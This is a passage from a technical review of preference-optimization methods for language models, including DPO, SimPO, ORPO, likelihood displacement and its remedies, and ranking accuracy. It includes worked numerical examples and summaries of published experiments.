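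| Test | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.2 3B, best run | 11.4% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B, best run | 26.8% | 28.2% | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B, mean of best three | 26.2% | 27.1% | 27.0% | 25.7% |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Maths, Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 28.9% | 29.7% |
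| Maths, Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.8% | 32.3% | 31.5% | 32.8% |

SimPO's advantage over DPO shrank to 0.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B, about the size of the standard error, and DPO scored higher with the 3B model and in both maths tests. The 8B experiment used only one learning rate for SimPO, so a fuller search might have raised its score a little. In the maths tests, SimPO had the full range of learning rates and several margins, but it still scored about 1.3 points lower than DPO.

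Part of the change may come from better settings for DPO. Its best β with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, which a search near the original DPO paper's default of 0.1 would have missed.

ORPO matched DPO only after Gorbatovski and colleagues split it into two stages, giving up the single stage of training that was its original attraction. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the original method had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran SFT first and then trained on the odds ratio without the imitation term, the win rate was 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Keeping the imitation term in the second stage gave only 13.4%. In the main experiment, they also multiplied the log-odds ratio by a tunable β, which added 3.5 points.

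Their case for removing the imitation term rests partly on an identity. The comparison in ORPO can be rewritten as

−log p(y_w) − log(1 − p(y_l)) + log [p(y_w)(1 − p(y_l)) + p(y_l)(1 − p(y_w))]

Since −log p(y_w) is the imitation loss, they argue that adding that loss separately may be redundant. But the last term can cancel the effect of −log p(y_w). Probabilities of 0.99 for the preferred response and 0.98 for the rejected one give the same loss, 0.40, as 0.02 and 0.01, because the odds ratios are equal. The comparison alone therefore doesn't keep the preferred response probable, and the experiments are better evidence for removing the imitation term than the identity is.

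Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model were generally more stable across learning rates and values of β, although their best results were no better. With a few exceptions, DPO and IPO also did better than the other methods when the SFT stage had used only 1–5% of the available data. A developer loses little by leaving out the reference model if they can tune hyperparameters carefully, but otherwise has a reason to keep it.

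These results don't cover every case in which SimPO had led. All the pairs came from existing datasets, whereas in Meng and colleagues' Instruct set-ups they came from the model itself. The comparison also left out CPO, so CPO's weak results from 2024 were not retested.

Whether a loss scores each response separately or uses only the difference between the two mattered more than whether it uses a reference model. The other four methods in the comparison, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, score each response separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, their best runs reached between 20.8% and 23.2% on AlpacaEval 2, below all four methods in the table. Three of them use a reference model and ASFT does not, so the reference model can't explain the gap. The gap disappeared in the summary test, which was easy for every method.

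Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by noting that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes a loss on separate scores but not a loss on their difference. Training with separate scores may therefore use some of the network's capacity to adjust each prompt's average score. They tested this with tiny networks on artificial data in which some prompts had higher scores overall. The gap was clear with three hidden units and vanished with more than four, when the network had enough capacity both to adjust the averages and to rank the responses.

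## When the ratio rises but the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but both can become less probable in the process. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The preference loss falls during training, but so does the average of log π(y_w | x) over the dataset. The probability lost by the pair goes to other responses, and whether this harms the model depends on which responses gain it.

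### Two policies with the same loss

In the four-response example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.20 and B 0.40. Suppose one policy gives A 0.50 and B 0.25, while another gives A 0.02 and B 0.01. Under both policies A is twice as probable as B, so h is log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39. At β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.139) = 0.626 for both, down from 0.693. But compared with the reference model, the first policy makes A 2.5 times as probable, while the second makes it a tenth as probable.

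The first of these policies leaves a probability of 0.25 for the good response C and the bad response D together, and the other leaves 0.97. As before, the loss doesn't depend on how that probability is split between them.

Preference accuracy, the usual measure of success, also doesn't show whether the preferred response has become less likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines it as how often the policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's, compared with the reference model. The paper notes that both responses may lose probability even when this ratio rises. Developers can detect displacement only by tracking the two log-probabilities separately.

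Displacement also occurs on pairs that the model wasn't trained on. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and found that the average log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell on the test set.

### When a training step lowers the preferred response

Let g_w be the gradient of log π(y_w | x) with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l the gradient of log π(y_l | x). A gradient descent step on the DPO loss for one pair changes the parameters by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight. C is always positive. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters:

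change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ C (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ C (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The preferred response loses probability when the inner product of the two gradients, g_w·g_l, is greater than ‖g_w‖², the inner product of g_w with itself. An inner product is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The inner product is 2, and the squared norms are 1 and 5. With C = 1, the preferred response's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected response's by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap grows by 2, so the loss falls even though both responses become less probable. In general, the gap changes by C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative.

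Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive this condition and call the effect gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient. There are three possible outcomes:

| Size of g_w·g_l | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | rises | falls |
| Between ‖g_w‖² and a larger ‖g_l‖² | falls | falls further |
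| Between ‖g_l‖² and a larger ‖g_w‖² | rises further | rises |

The inner product is at most the average of the two squared norms, so it can't exceed both. When each response has its own logit, the inner product for A and B is −0.30 at the starting probabilities, so A's probability must rise.

Dividing the condition by the lengths of the two gradients gives an equivalent one: the preferred response becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds ‖g_w‖ / ‖g_l‖. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. Yuan and colleagues often found that it was longer. One possible reason is that gradients are larger for tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

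Yang and colleagues measured these inner products on UltraFeedback's test pairs, using Llama 3 8B after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. A positive inner product pushes the preferred response's probability down, but the probability falls only if the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖², so this figure does not show how often it would fall. The inner product was below ‖g_l‖² for 81.7% of the pairs. For most of the others, a small training step on that pair alone would make the rejected response more probable, which matters if the rejected response is unsafe.

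### Words that appear in both responses

Shared words are one reason the two responses can have similar gradients. Suppose the preferred response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is the same except for the word "negative". The word "sentiment" might have a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative". Raising the probability of the preferred response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 0.1, and lowering the probability of the rejected response pushes it down by 0.2. If the network treats the two contexts almost identically, the net push on that logit is downward in both.

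Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for responses that differ in one word. They assume that the shared ending is at least as probable after the preferred word as after the rejected one. To first order, a DPO step then raises the probability of the preferred word, lowers the probabilities of the words after it in the preferred response, and leaves those of the words before it unchanged. The log-probability of the whole preferred response tends to fall more when the shared ending is longer.

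They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more probable. Adding "sentiment" to both answers made the preferred one less probable, and adding "sentiment based on my judgement" lowered its probability further. In a version where the two answers shared words, the gradients for the contrasting words had a negative cosine similarity, while those for some of the shared words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

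In the runs with shared endings, g_w·g_l stayed below ‖g_w‖², so in theory the preferred response should have become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Training steps are finite, and common optimisers rescale the gradient for each parameter. The condition explains how both responses can become less likely, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen in a particular run.

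### Single-token answers and embedding geometry

Razin and colleagues found displacement even when the preferred and rejected responses shared no words and the model trained on only one pair. They used Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with in a single token. They first trained each model for one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

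| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; also "yes" and "Yeah" |
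| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest drop in the preferred response's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, did little harm because the answer kept its meaning. The tokens that gained probability included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front. The drop for "Sure" was smaller but did more harm, because "No" and "Never" gained probability.

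Razin and colleagues found similar effects with IPO and with models that had not gone through SFT. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large numbers of training pairs, multi-token responses or the SFT stage. These factors may make displacement worse, but the single-token experiments show that it can happen without them.

The explanation is in the model's last layer. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding v. Each token z has a list of the same length, its unembedding u_z, and the token's logit is the inner product u_z·v. The gradient of log π(No) − log π(Never) with respect to v is u_No − u_Never. When training moves v in this direction, the logit of every token z changes in proportion to u_z·(u_No − u_Never).

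In an invented example, the unembeddings are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents agreement. "No" is a milder denial than "Never", so the difference u_No − u_Never = (1, 0) points towards agreement. Adding this difference to v changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1.

| Steps | No | Never | Yes | No / Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
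| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.011 | 0.460 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.864 | 126 |

The ratio of "No" to "Never" grows at every step, but after two steps the model usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of single-token responses, the downward push on the preferred token grows with the inner product of the two tokens' unembeddings. It also grows when the unembeddings of other probable tokens align with the difference between those two. Other terms in their formula push the preferred token up. The invented example leaves out one of these terms, which comes from changes to the unembeddings during training. The theory treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter and does not model the network that produces it.

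### Hidden-embedding similarity and the CHES score

In a longer response, the model produces a hidden embedding at every position. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings for the preferred response and S_l the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = S_w·S_l − ‖S_w‖²

The CHES score has the same form as the first-order condition, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. For the weights of the last layer, the inner product of the two gradients is a sum over pairs of positions. Each term is the inner product of two hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive, and the score sets them all to 1. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

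To test the CHES score, the researchers calculated it for the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs, taken from five points across the range of scores. In the UltraFeedback test, ranking the sets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for all three models. Preferred responses became much less probable after training on high-scoring pairs and more probable after training on low-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity predicted displacement poorly: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of their last hidden embeddings.

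Length may account for part of the score's success. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to S_w·S_l. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues did not use length alone as a baseline in this test. When they later used CHES to filter data, they divided its terms by the responses' lengths.

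### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute displacement to the part of the update that lowers the rejected response's probability. It lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its probability, so the most probable of these other tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows one step of size 1 on four tokens.

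| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.692 |
| Second | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.203 |
| Third | 0.14 | +0.14 | 0.102 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token started with a probability of only 0.01, but the most probable token gained 0.09. Nearly all of that gain came from two tokens that no judge had rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in logistic regression. It tends to be stronger when the model is already confident in a few tokens and when the rejected token is improbable, as it often is in text from another source.

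The squeezing effect might explain a result in Ren and Sutherland's language model experiments. They tracked responses similar to the preferred or rejected one, and none became more probable during DPO. They suggest that the missing probability goes to whatever outputs were already most likely, which might make the model repeat phrases. They also found that displacement was worse when the model had gone through more SFT before DPO.

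Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing effect alone can't cause displacement. If the preferred and rejected tokens share a softmax, the push that raises the preferred token cancels the effect on all other tokens, as in the gradient of the log-ratio for A and B. Ren and Sutherland's mathematical analysis assumes single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, so the preferred token can't lose probability in that setting.

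The objection is correct for that setting, but the cancellation ends where two longer responses diverge. Squeezing can then change the predictions that follow the rejected text, and shared weights can spread the change to other contexts. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training, which combines upward and downward pushes, is more complicated than their proof. Squeezing plausibly explains where the probability goes after a strong downward push, but similar embeddings or gradients better explain why the preferred response also becomes less likely.

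*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the squeezing analysis to models that process images as well as text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses whose loss is already small but whose gradient remains large and noisy. DPO shrinks the weight on each pair, but according to the paper this is often too weak to control the downward push.

### When a fall is harmless or even correct

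Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign for such tasks. An open-ended question usually has many good answers, so it matters little if one wording becomes less likely.

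Sometimes the best policy for the RLHF objective also makes the preferred response less probable. In the four-response example, suppose A has a score of 0, B and D have −1.10, and C has 1.10. Judges still prefer A to B three times in four. At β = 1 the best policy gives A a probability of 0.158, B 0.105, C 0.711 and D 0.026. A falls from 0.20 because the policy moves probability to C, which has a higher score. But a dataset that compares only A with B has no information about C, so DPO could reach this policy only through what the network had learned elsewhere.

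Displacement is less likely to be harmless in mathematics. Few responses to a problem are correct, so when a correct solution loses probability, that probability is likely to go to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that this may explain earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning tests.

Yuan and colleagues add that the probability of the preferred response should rise, or at least not fall, when that response comes from a much stronger model or a careful human demonstrator. If both responses come from a model still in training, the preferred one may be only the less bad of two poor answers, so it is less clear that its probability should rise.

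### Training a model to refuse

To see whether displacement could damage safety training, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. The researchers always ranked refusals above non-refusals, and used a reward model to rank responses with the same label. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

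After DPO, both models refused less often. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the training data contained only unsafe prompts and no pairs in which a non-refusal was preferred to a refusal.

Both models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts the preferred and rejected responses were both refusals. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". It lowers the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and probability can shift from both to compliant responses. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals also tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or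 only on pairs with two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

### How the remedies change the loss

Most remedies make the loss depend on the preferred response's own probability. An imitation term adds −λ log π(y_w | x), as in CPO. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only while the preferred response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

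−log σ(βh − λ max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x)))

Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − fβ log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The table compares these losses for the two policies that have the same DPO loss, using β = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and f = 0.5.

| Loss | Reference model | A 0.50, B 0.25 | A 0.02, B 0.01 |
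|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| DPO with imitation term | 0.854 | 0.696 | 1.017 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.740 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.716 |

Under all three remedies, the policy that gives A a probability of 0.02 has a higher loss than the reference model, so training discourages that policy. None of the remedies depends on how the remaining probability is divided between C and D.

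The remedies also give the preferred response's gradient more weight relative to the rejected one's. Let k be this relative weight, which is 1 in DPO. If the preferred response's gradient is (1, 0) and the rejected one's is (2, 1), a step changes the preferred log-probability by k − 2 and the rejected one by 2k − 5.

| k | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
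| 1 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 2.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 2.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

Only values between 2 and 2.5 raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. Above 3, the model learns to imitate the preferred response, but the ratio falls.

With DPO-Shift, k is 1/f. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1, but at f = 0.9 both responses in this example would still become less likely, only more slowly. With DPO-Positive, k is 1 + λ/β while the preferred response is below its reference probability, and 1 otherwise. This penalty doesn't rule out displacement. If λ equals β, the loss can still fall if the rejected log-probability drops more than twice as far as the preferred one.

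With an imitation term, k depends on the pair's weight in the DPO loss. At β = λ = 0.1, k is 3 at the start of training and about 9 at h = 20, so the imitation term dominates more as the model separates the pair better.

Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length, which sets k to ‖g_l‖ / ‖g_w‖, or 2.24 in the example. To first order, this never lowers the probability of the preferred response or raises that of the rejected one. They also suggest comparing only the tokens that distinguish the two responses, which would remove the effect of shared words.

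### How well the remedies work

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Under DPO, both the preferred and rejected responses became less probable. Under four methods with imitation terms, including DPO-Positive and CPO, the preferred response consistently became more probable. This doesn't show that the models wrote better summaries. Gorbatovski and colleagues found with ORPO that keeping an imitation term after a separate SFT stage can make a model's answers much worse.

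Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. It kept preferred responses more probable than DPO did, but the gap in implicit reward was smaller. They predict this trade-off from the gradients. Reducing f makes the preferred response more likely when g_w·g_l is positive, but it also weakens the training signal that makes the rejected response less likely. DPO-Shift could outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, and it consistently won a head-to-head comparison that the researchers designed to show its benefits. The accuracy of the implicit rewards fell only slightly when f was close to 1.

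Filtering removes pairs whose responses are too similar and leaves the loss unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Adding an imitation term to DPO on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results to filtering at 5%, but keeping more brought displacement back and lowered refusal rates.

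Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, and the refusal task may suit filtering unusually well. The most useful pairs for that task contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, so a developer could try using the judge's labels to keep only those pairs before calculating any embeddings. Training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled responses, which came from a diverse set of models, also avoided displacement without a change to the loss. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction following, where a pair of similar responses may still teach the model something useful about style or accuracy.

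Some pairs in public datasets are too similar for a model to learn much from them. Yang and colleagues found one in UltraFeedback whose preferred and rejected responses were both "Female." The two responses have identical gradients, so the pair has no effect on training. Another pair has two almost identical sentences about a character called Dan taking a coke from a cooler. A near-duplicate like this does produce an update, and the two responses share most of their words.

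The three groups used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies. They worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters, all released by 2024.

Most proposals from 2026 try to control more precisely how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes this strength depend on the current probabilities of the two responses in each pair. *ACPO* (2026), a method for vision-language models, rescales the rejected response's reward during training, as DPO-Shift can, but adjusts the scale to the complexity of the example. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence, the penalty from which DPO's loss is derived, with other measures of distance from the reference model.

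Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, focus on pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference signal. Their method looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, a stricter requirement than raising the ratio. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates new responses at every iteration instead of using fixed preference pairs. It also defines a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

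## When the loss falls but responses are still ranked wrongly

In the four-response example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.20 and B 0.40, a ratio of 0.5. Suppose DPO at β = 0.1 raises that ratio to 0.9. Then h is log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.664, but the model is still more likely to write B, the rejected response. A falling loss means that the ratio has risen since training began, but the preferred response may still be less likely than the rejected one.

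A pair can stay in the wrong order because the reference model gave the rejected response a much higher probability to begin with, because the network can't adjust its probabilities freely enough, or because people's preferences don't fit any set of scores.

### How far the reference model has to be overcome

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from reward accuracy, which compares implicit rewards. A pair is correct by reward accuracy when h is positive. At a ratio of 0.9, the pair of A and B is correct by reward accuracy but wrong by ranking accuracy.

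Let c be the rejected response's lead under the reference model, log π_ref(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x). The policy's log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response is h − c, so the policy ranks the pair correctly once h reaches c. Because the DPO loss falls as h rises, this happens exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). Chen and colleagues state this as a theorem.

The target ratio gives a corresponding condition on the votes. If a share p of judges choose the preferred response, perfect training ends at βh = log(p / (1 − p)). The preferred response then becomes more probable than the rejected one only if p exceeds σ(βc). The table gives both thresholds at β = 0.1 and DPO's weight on the pair when the two responses are equally probable.

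| Rejected response's lead, c | Loss at which the two tie | Share of votes needed | Weight at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.659 | 51.7% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 62.2% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73.1% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88.1% | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

Length alone can produce a lead as large as 50. If the preferred response has 50 more tokens than the rejected one, and each extra token has a log-probability of −1, the rejected response leads by 50. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses tend to be longer.

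IPO's loss reaches zero at h = 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ = 0.1. At that setting, if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability lead above 5, the pair stays in the wrong order even when IPO fits it perfectly.

### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in 16 openly available models on six preference datasets, using samples of 1,000 examples. On most of the datasets, preference training had made little difference to accuracy. On the test set of HH-RLHF, where guessing would give 50%, Tülu 2 7B ranked 46.7% of pairs correctly before DPO and 46.1% after it. For Zephyr 7B, the figures were 46.2% and 46.5%.

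To find out how much of this the objective itself could explain, they calculated an idealised ranking accuracy, which is how often the preferred response would be ranked higher if training were perfect. They did this by applying the formula for the target ratio to every pair. The calculation requires the split of votes on each pair, so they used validation data from AlpacaFarm, where several people had judged each one. The idealised figures below are medians over a range of values of β.

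| Model | Actual, per-token average | Idealised | Actual, whole response | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Part of each gap may be a failure to generalise rather than failed optimisation, because the idealised figure is for a model trained to the optimum on AlpacaFarm's own pairs, while the actual models learned from other data, much of it undocumented. The idealised figure is also inflated by pairs on which all the judges agreed. Chen and colleagues replaced a unanimous vote with a share slightly below 1, which at a small β still implies a very large target ratio. Each pair had only a few judges, and many of the unanimous votes would not have been unanimous in a larger group.

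Their training experiment avoids the first problem because it measures accuracy on the training pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, using three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the training loss fell throughout. But when the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting.

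Most of the pairs that the trained models ranked correctly were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones, which fits the table of thresholds, since longer texts allow larger leads. The experiment used one dataset, but the theorem about the loss applies to any dataset.

A model with low ranking accuracy can still be good, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A thorough 300-token answer will usually be less probable, as an exact sequence, than a poor ten-token answer. Even a model that almost always writes thorough answers can rank that pair wrongly, because it spreads its probability over a vast number of thorough answers.

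### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only when the ranking is right?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the reference model's influence. (This is a different group from the one that proposed DPO-Shift.) They argue that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption, namely that the best policy for the RLHF objective gives every preferred response a higher probability than its rejected counterpart. This holds when, for every pair,

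log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) > −[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] / β

Their central theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds.

The four-response example contradicts the "only if". At β = 5, with three in four judges preferring A to B, the reward gap is 1.10 and the right-hand side of the condition is −0.22. The reference log-ratio is −0.69, so the condition fails. But RLHF and DPO have the same target ratio of A to B, 0.62, so both wrongly rank B above A.

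In the derivation, the reward difference equals β times the difference between two log-ratios. This identity holds whatever their signs, so the derivation doesn't depend on which response the model ranks higher. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix, saying that the assumption concerns whether the objectives are equivalent and isn't needed for the substitution. They also accept that RLHF can favour the rejected response, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

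Their remaining argument is that the DPO loss always falls as h rises, so DPO pushes the ratio towards infinity while RLHF stops at a finite value. The proof starts from the best RLHF policy and shows that slightly raising the preferred response's log-ratio lowers the DPO loss. This result holds only if every label favours the same response. When a quarter of the judges choose B, raising the ratio above the best RLHF policy's value increases DPO's expected loss.

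With one-sided labels, the argument applies to every pair, including those that satisfy the condition. Even if the reference model already favoured A, unanimous labels would push DPO's ratio towards infinity, away from RLHF's finite optimum for the true reward. This is the same problem of unanimous labels that motivated IPO, and it doesn't depend on the ranking condition. The other half of the proof, which shows that the two methods agree when the condition holds, uses the true preference probabilities instead. This change of data between the two halves is why the condition appears to determine whether the methods agree.

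The practical observation behind the theorem still holds. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" as the set of policies that improve on the reference model's log-ratio for a pair but still favour the rejected response. In the example, a policy with a ratio of 0.9 is in this set. Such policies exist whenever the reference model favours the rejected response, and a low DPO loss doesn't rule them out.

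Yang and colleagues also found that their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the average correction from the reward (the reward gap divided by β) was only 0.20.

That correction is suspiciously small. It implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that judges choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. The scores were probably on a different scale from the log-odds of preference. If judges favored the preferred response three to one, the correction would be 11. With that correction, and if the log-ratios follow a normal distribution, the condition would fail for about 37% of pairs, so the phenomenon would still be common.

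### Whether the gradient vanishes before the order changes

According to Yang and colleagues, policies can get stuck giving the rejected response a higher probability, because DPO's gradient weakens as the policy's log-ratio rises towards 0. The weight on a pair depends on h, how far the log-ratio has moved from its value under the reference model, so the weight when the log-ratio reaches 0 depends on where the pair started. Every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the weight on reaching 0 is 0.38 for a pair that started at −5, 0.12 for one that started at −20, and about 0.00005 for one that started at −100, by which point training on that last pair has effectively stopped.

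The claim therefore holds for large leads but not for small ones. A log-ratio of 0 has no special effect on the gradient. When a pair starts at +5 and moves to +10, its weight fades in the same way. Every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, including the badly ranked pairs that the paper suggests begin with a small weight.

"Trapped" is also too strong, because the weight never reaches zero. By the earlier calculation for separate logits, overcoming a lead of 20 takes about 420 steps, and overcoming a lead of 100 takes about 1.1 million. Given a standard deviation of 47, a typical dataset will have many pairs with leads around 20 and some with leads too large for any realistic amount of training to reverse.

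### Constrained preference optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy is constrained preference optimization. They abbreviate it to CPO, like the older contrastive preference optimization, but the two methods are unrelated. They add a term to the RLHF objective, γ times the average log-ratio over the dataset, and derive this loss:

−log σ(βh − γ[1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is DPO with an offset, as in ODPO, except that the offset depends on the reference model's probabilities rather than the difference in quality. In the four-response example, the bracket is 1/0.20 + 1/0.40 = 7.5. At β = 5, the minimum of the expected loss moves from βh = 1.10 to 1.10 + 7.5γ, and A becomes more probable than B once γ exceeds 0.32.

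The derivation has a gap because the KL penalty doesn't bound the added term, which is the naive log-ratio objective multiplied by γ. As B's probability approaches zero and the probabilities of the other three responses scale up in proportion, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.51, but the added term grows without limit. The augmented objective therefore has no maximum, and the "optimal policy" from which the loss is derived is only a point where the gradient is zero. The loss is still usable because its offset is a constant for each pair.

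The size of the offset is a more practical difficulty. For two 100-token responses whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8, the bracket is about 10 billion. At γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the offset would be about 2.5 billion and every pair would have a weight of 1, which would reduce the method to the plain ratio objective. A working implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens. The offset also doesn't depend on which response the reference model ranks higher, so a correctly ranked pair gets a large offset too if the model gives both responses low probabilities.

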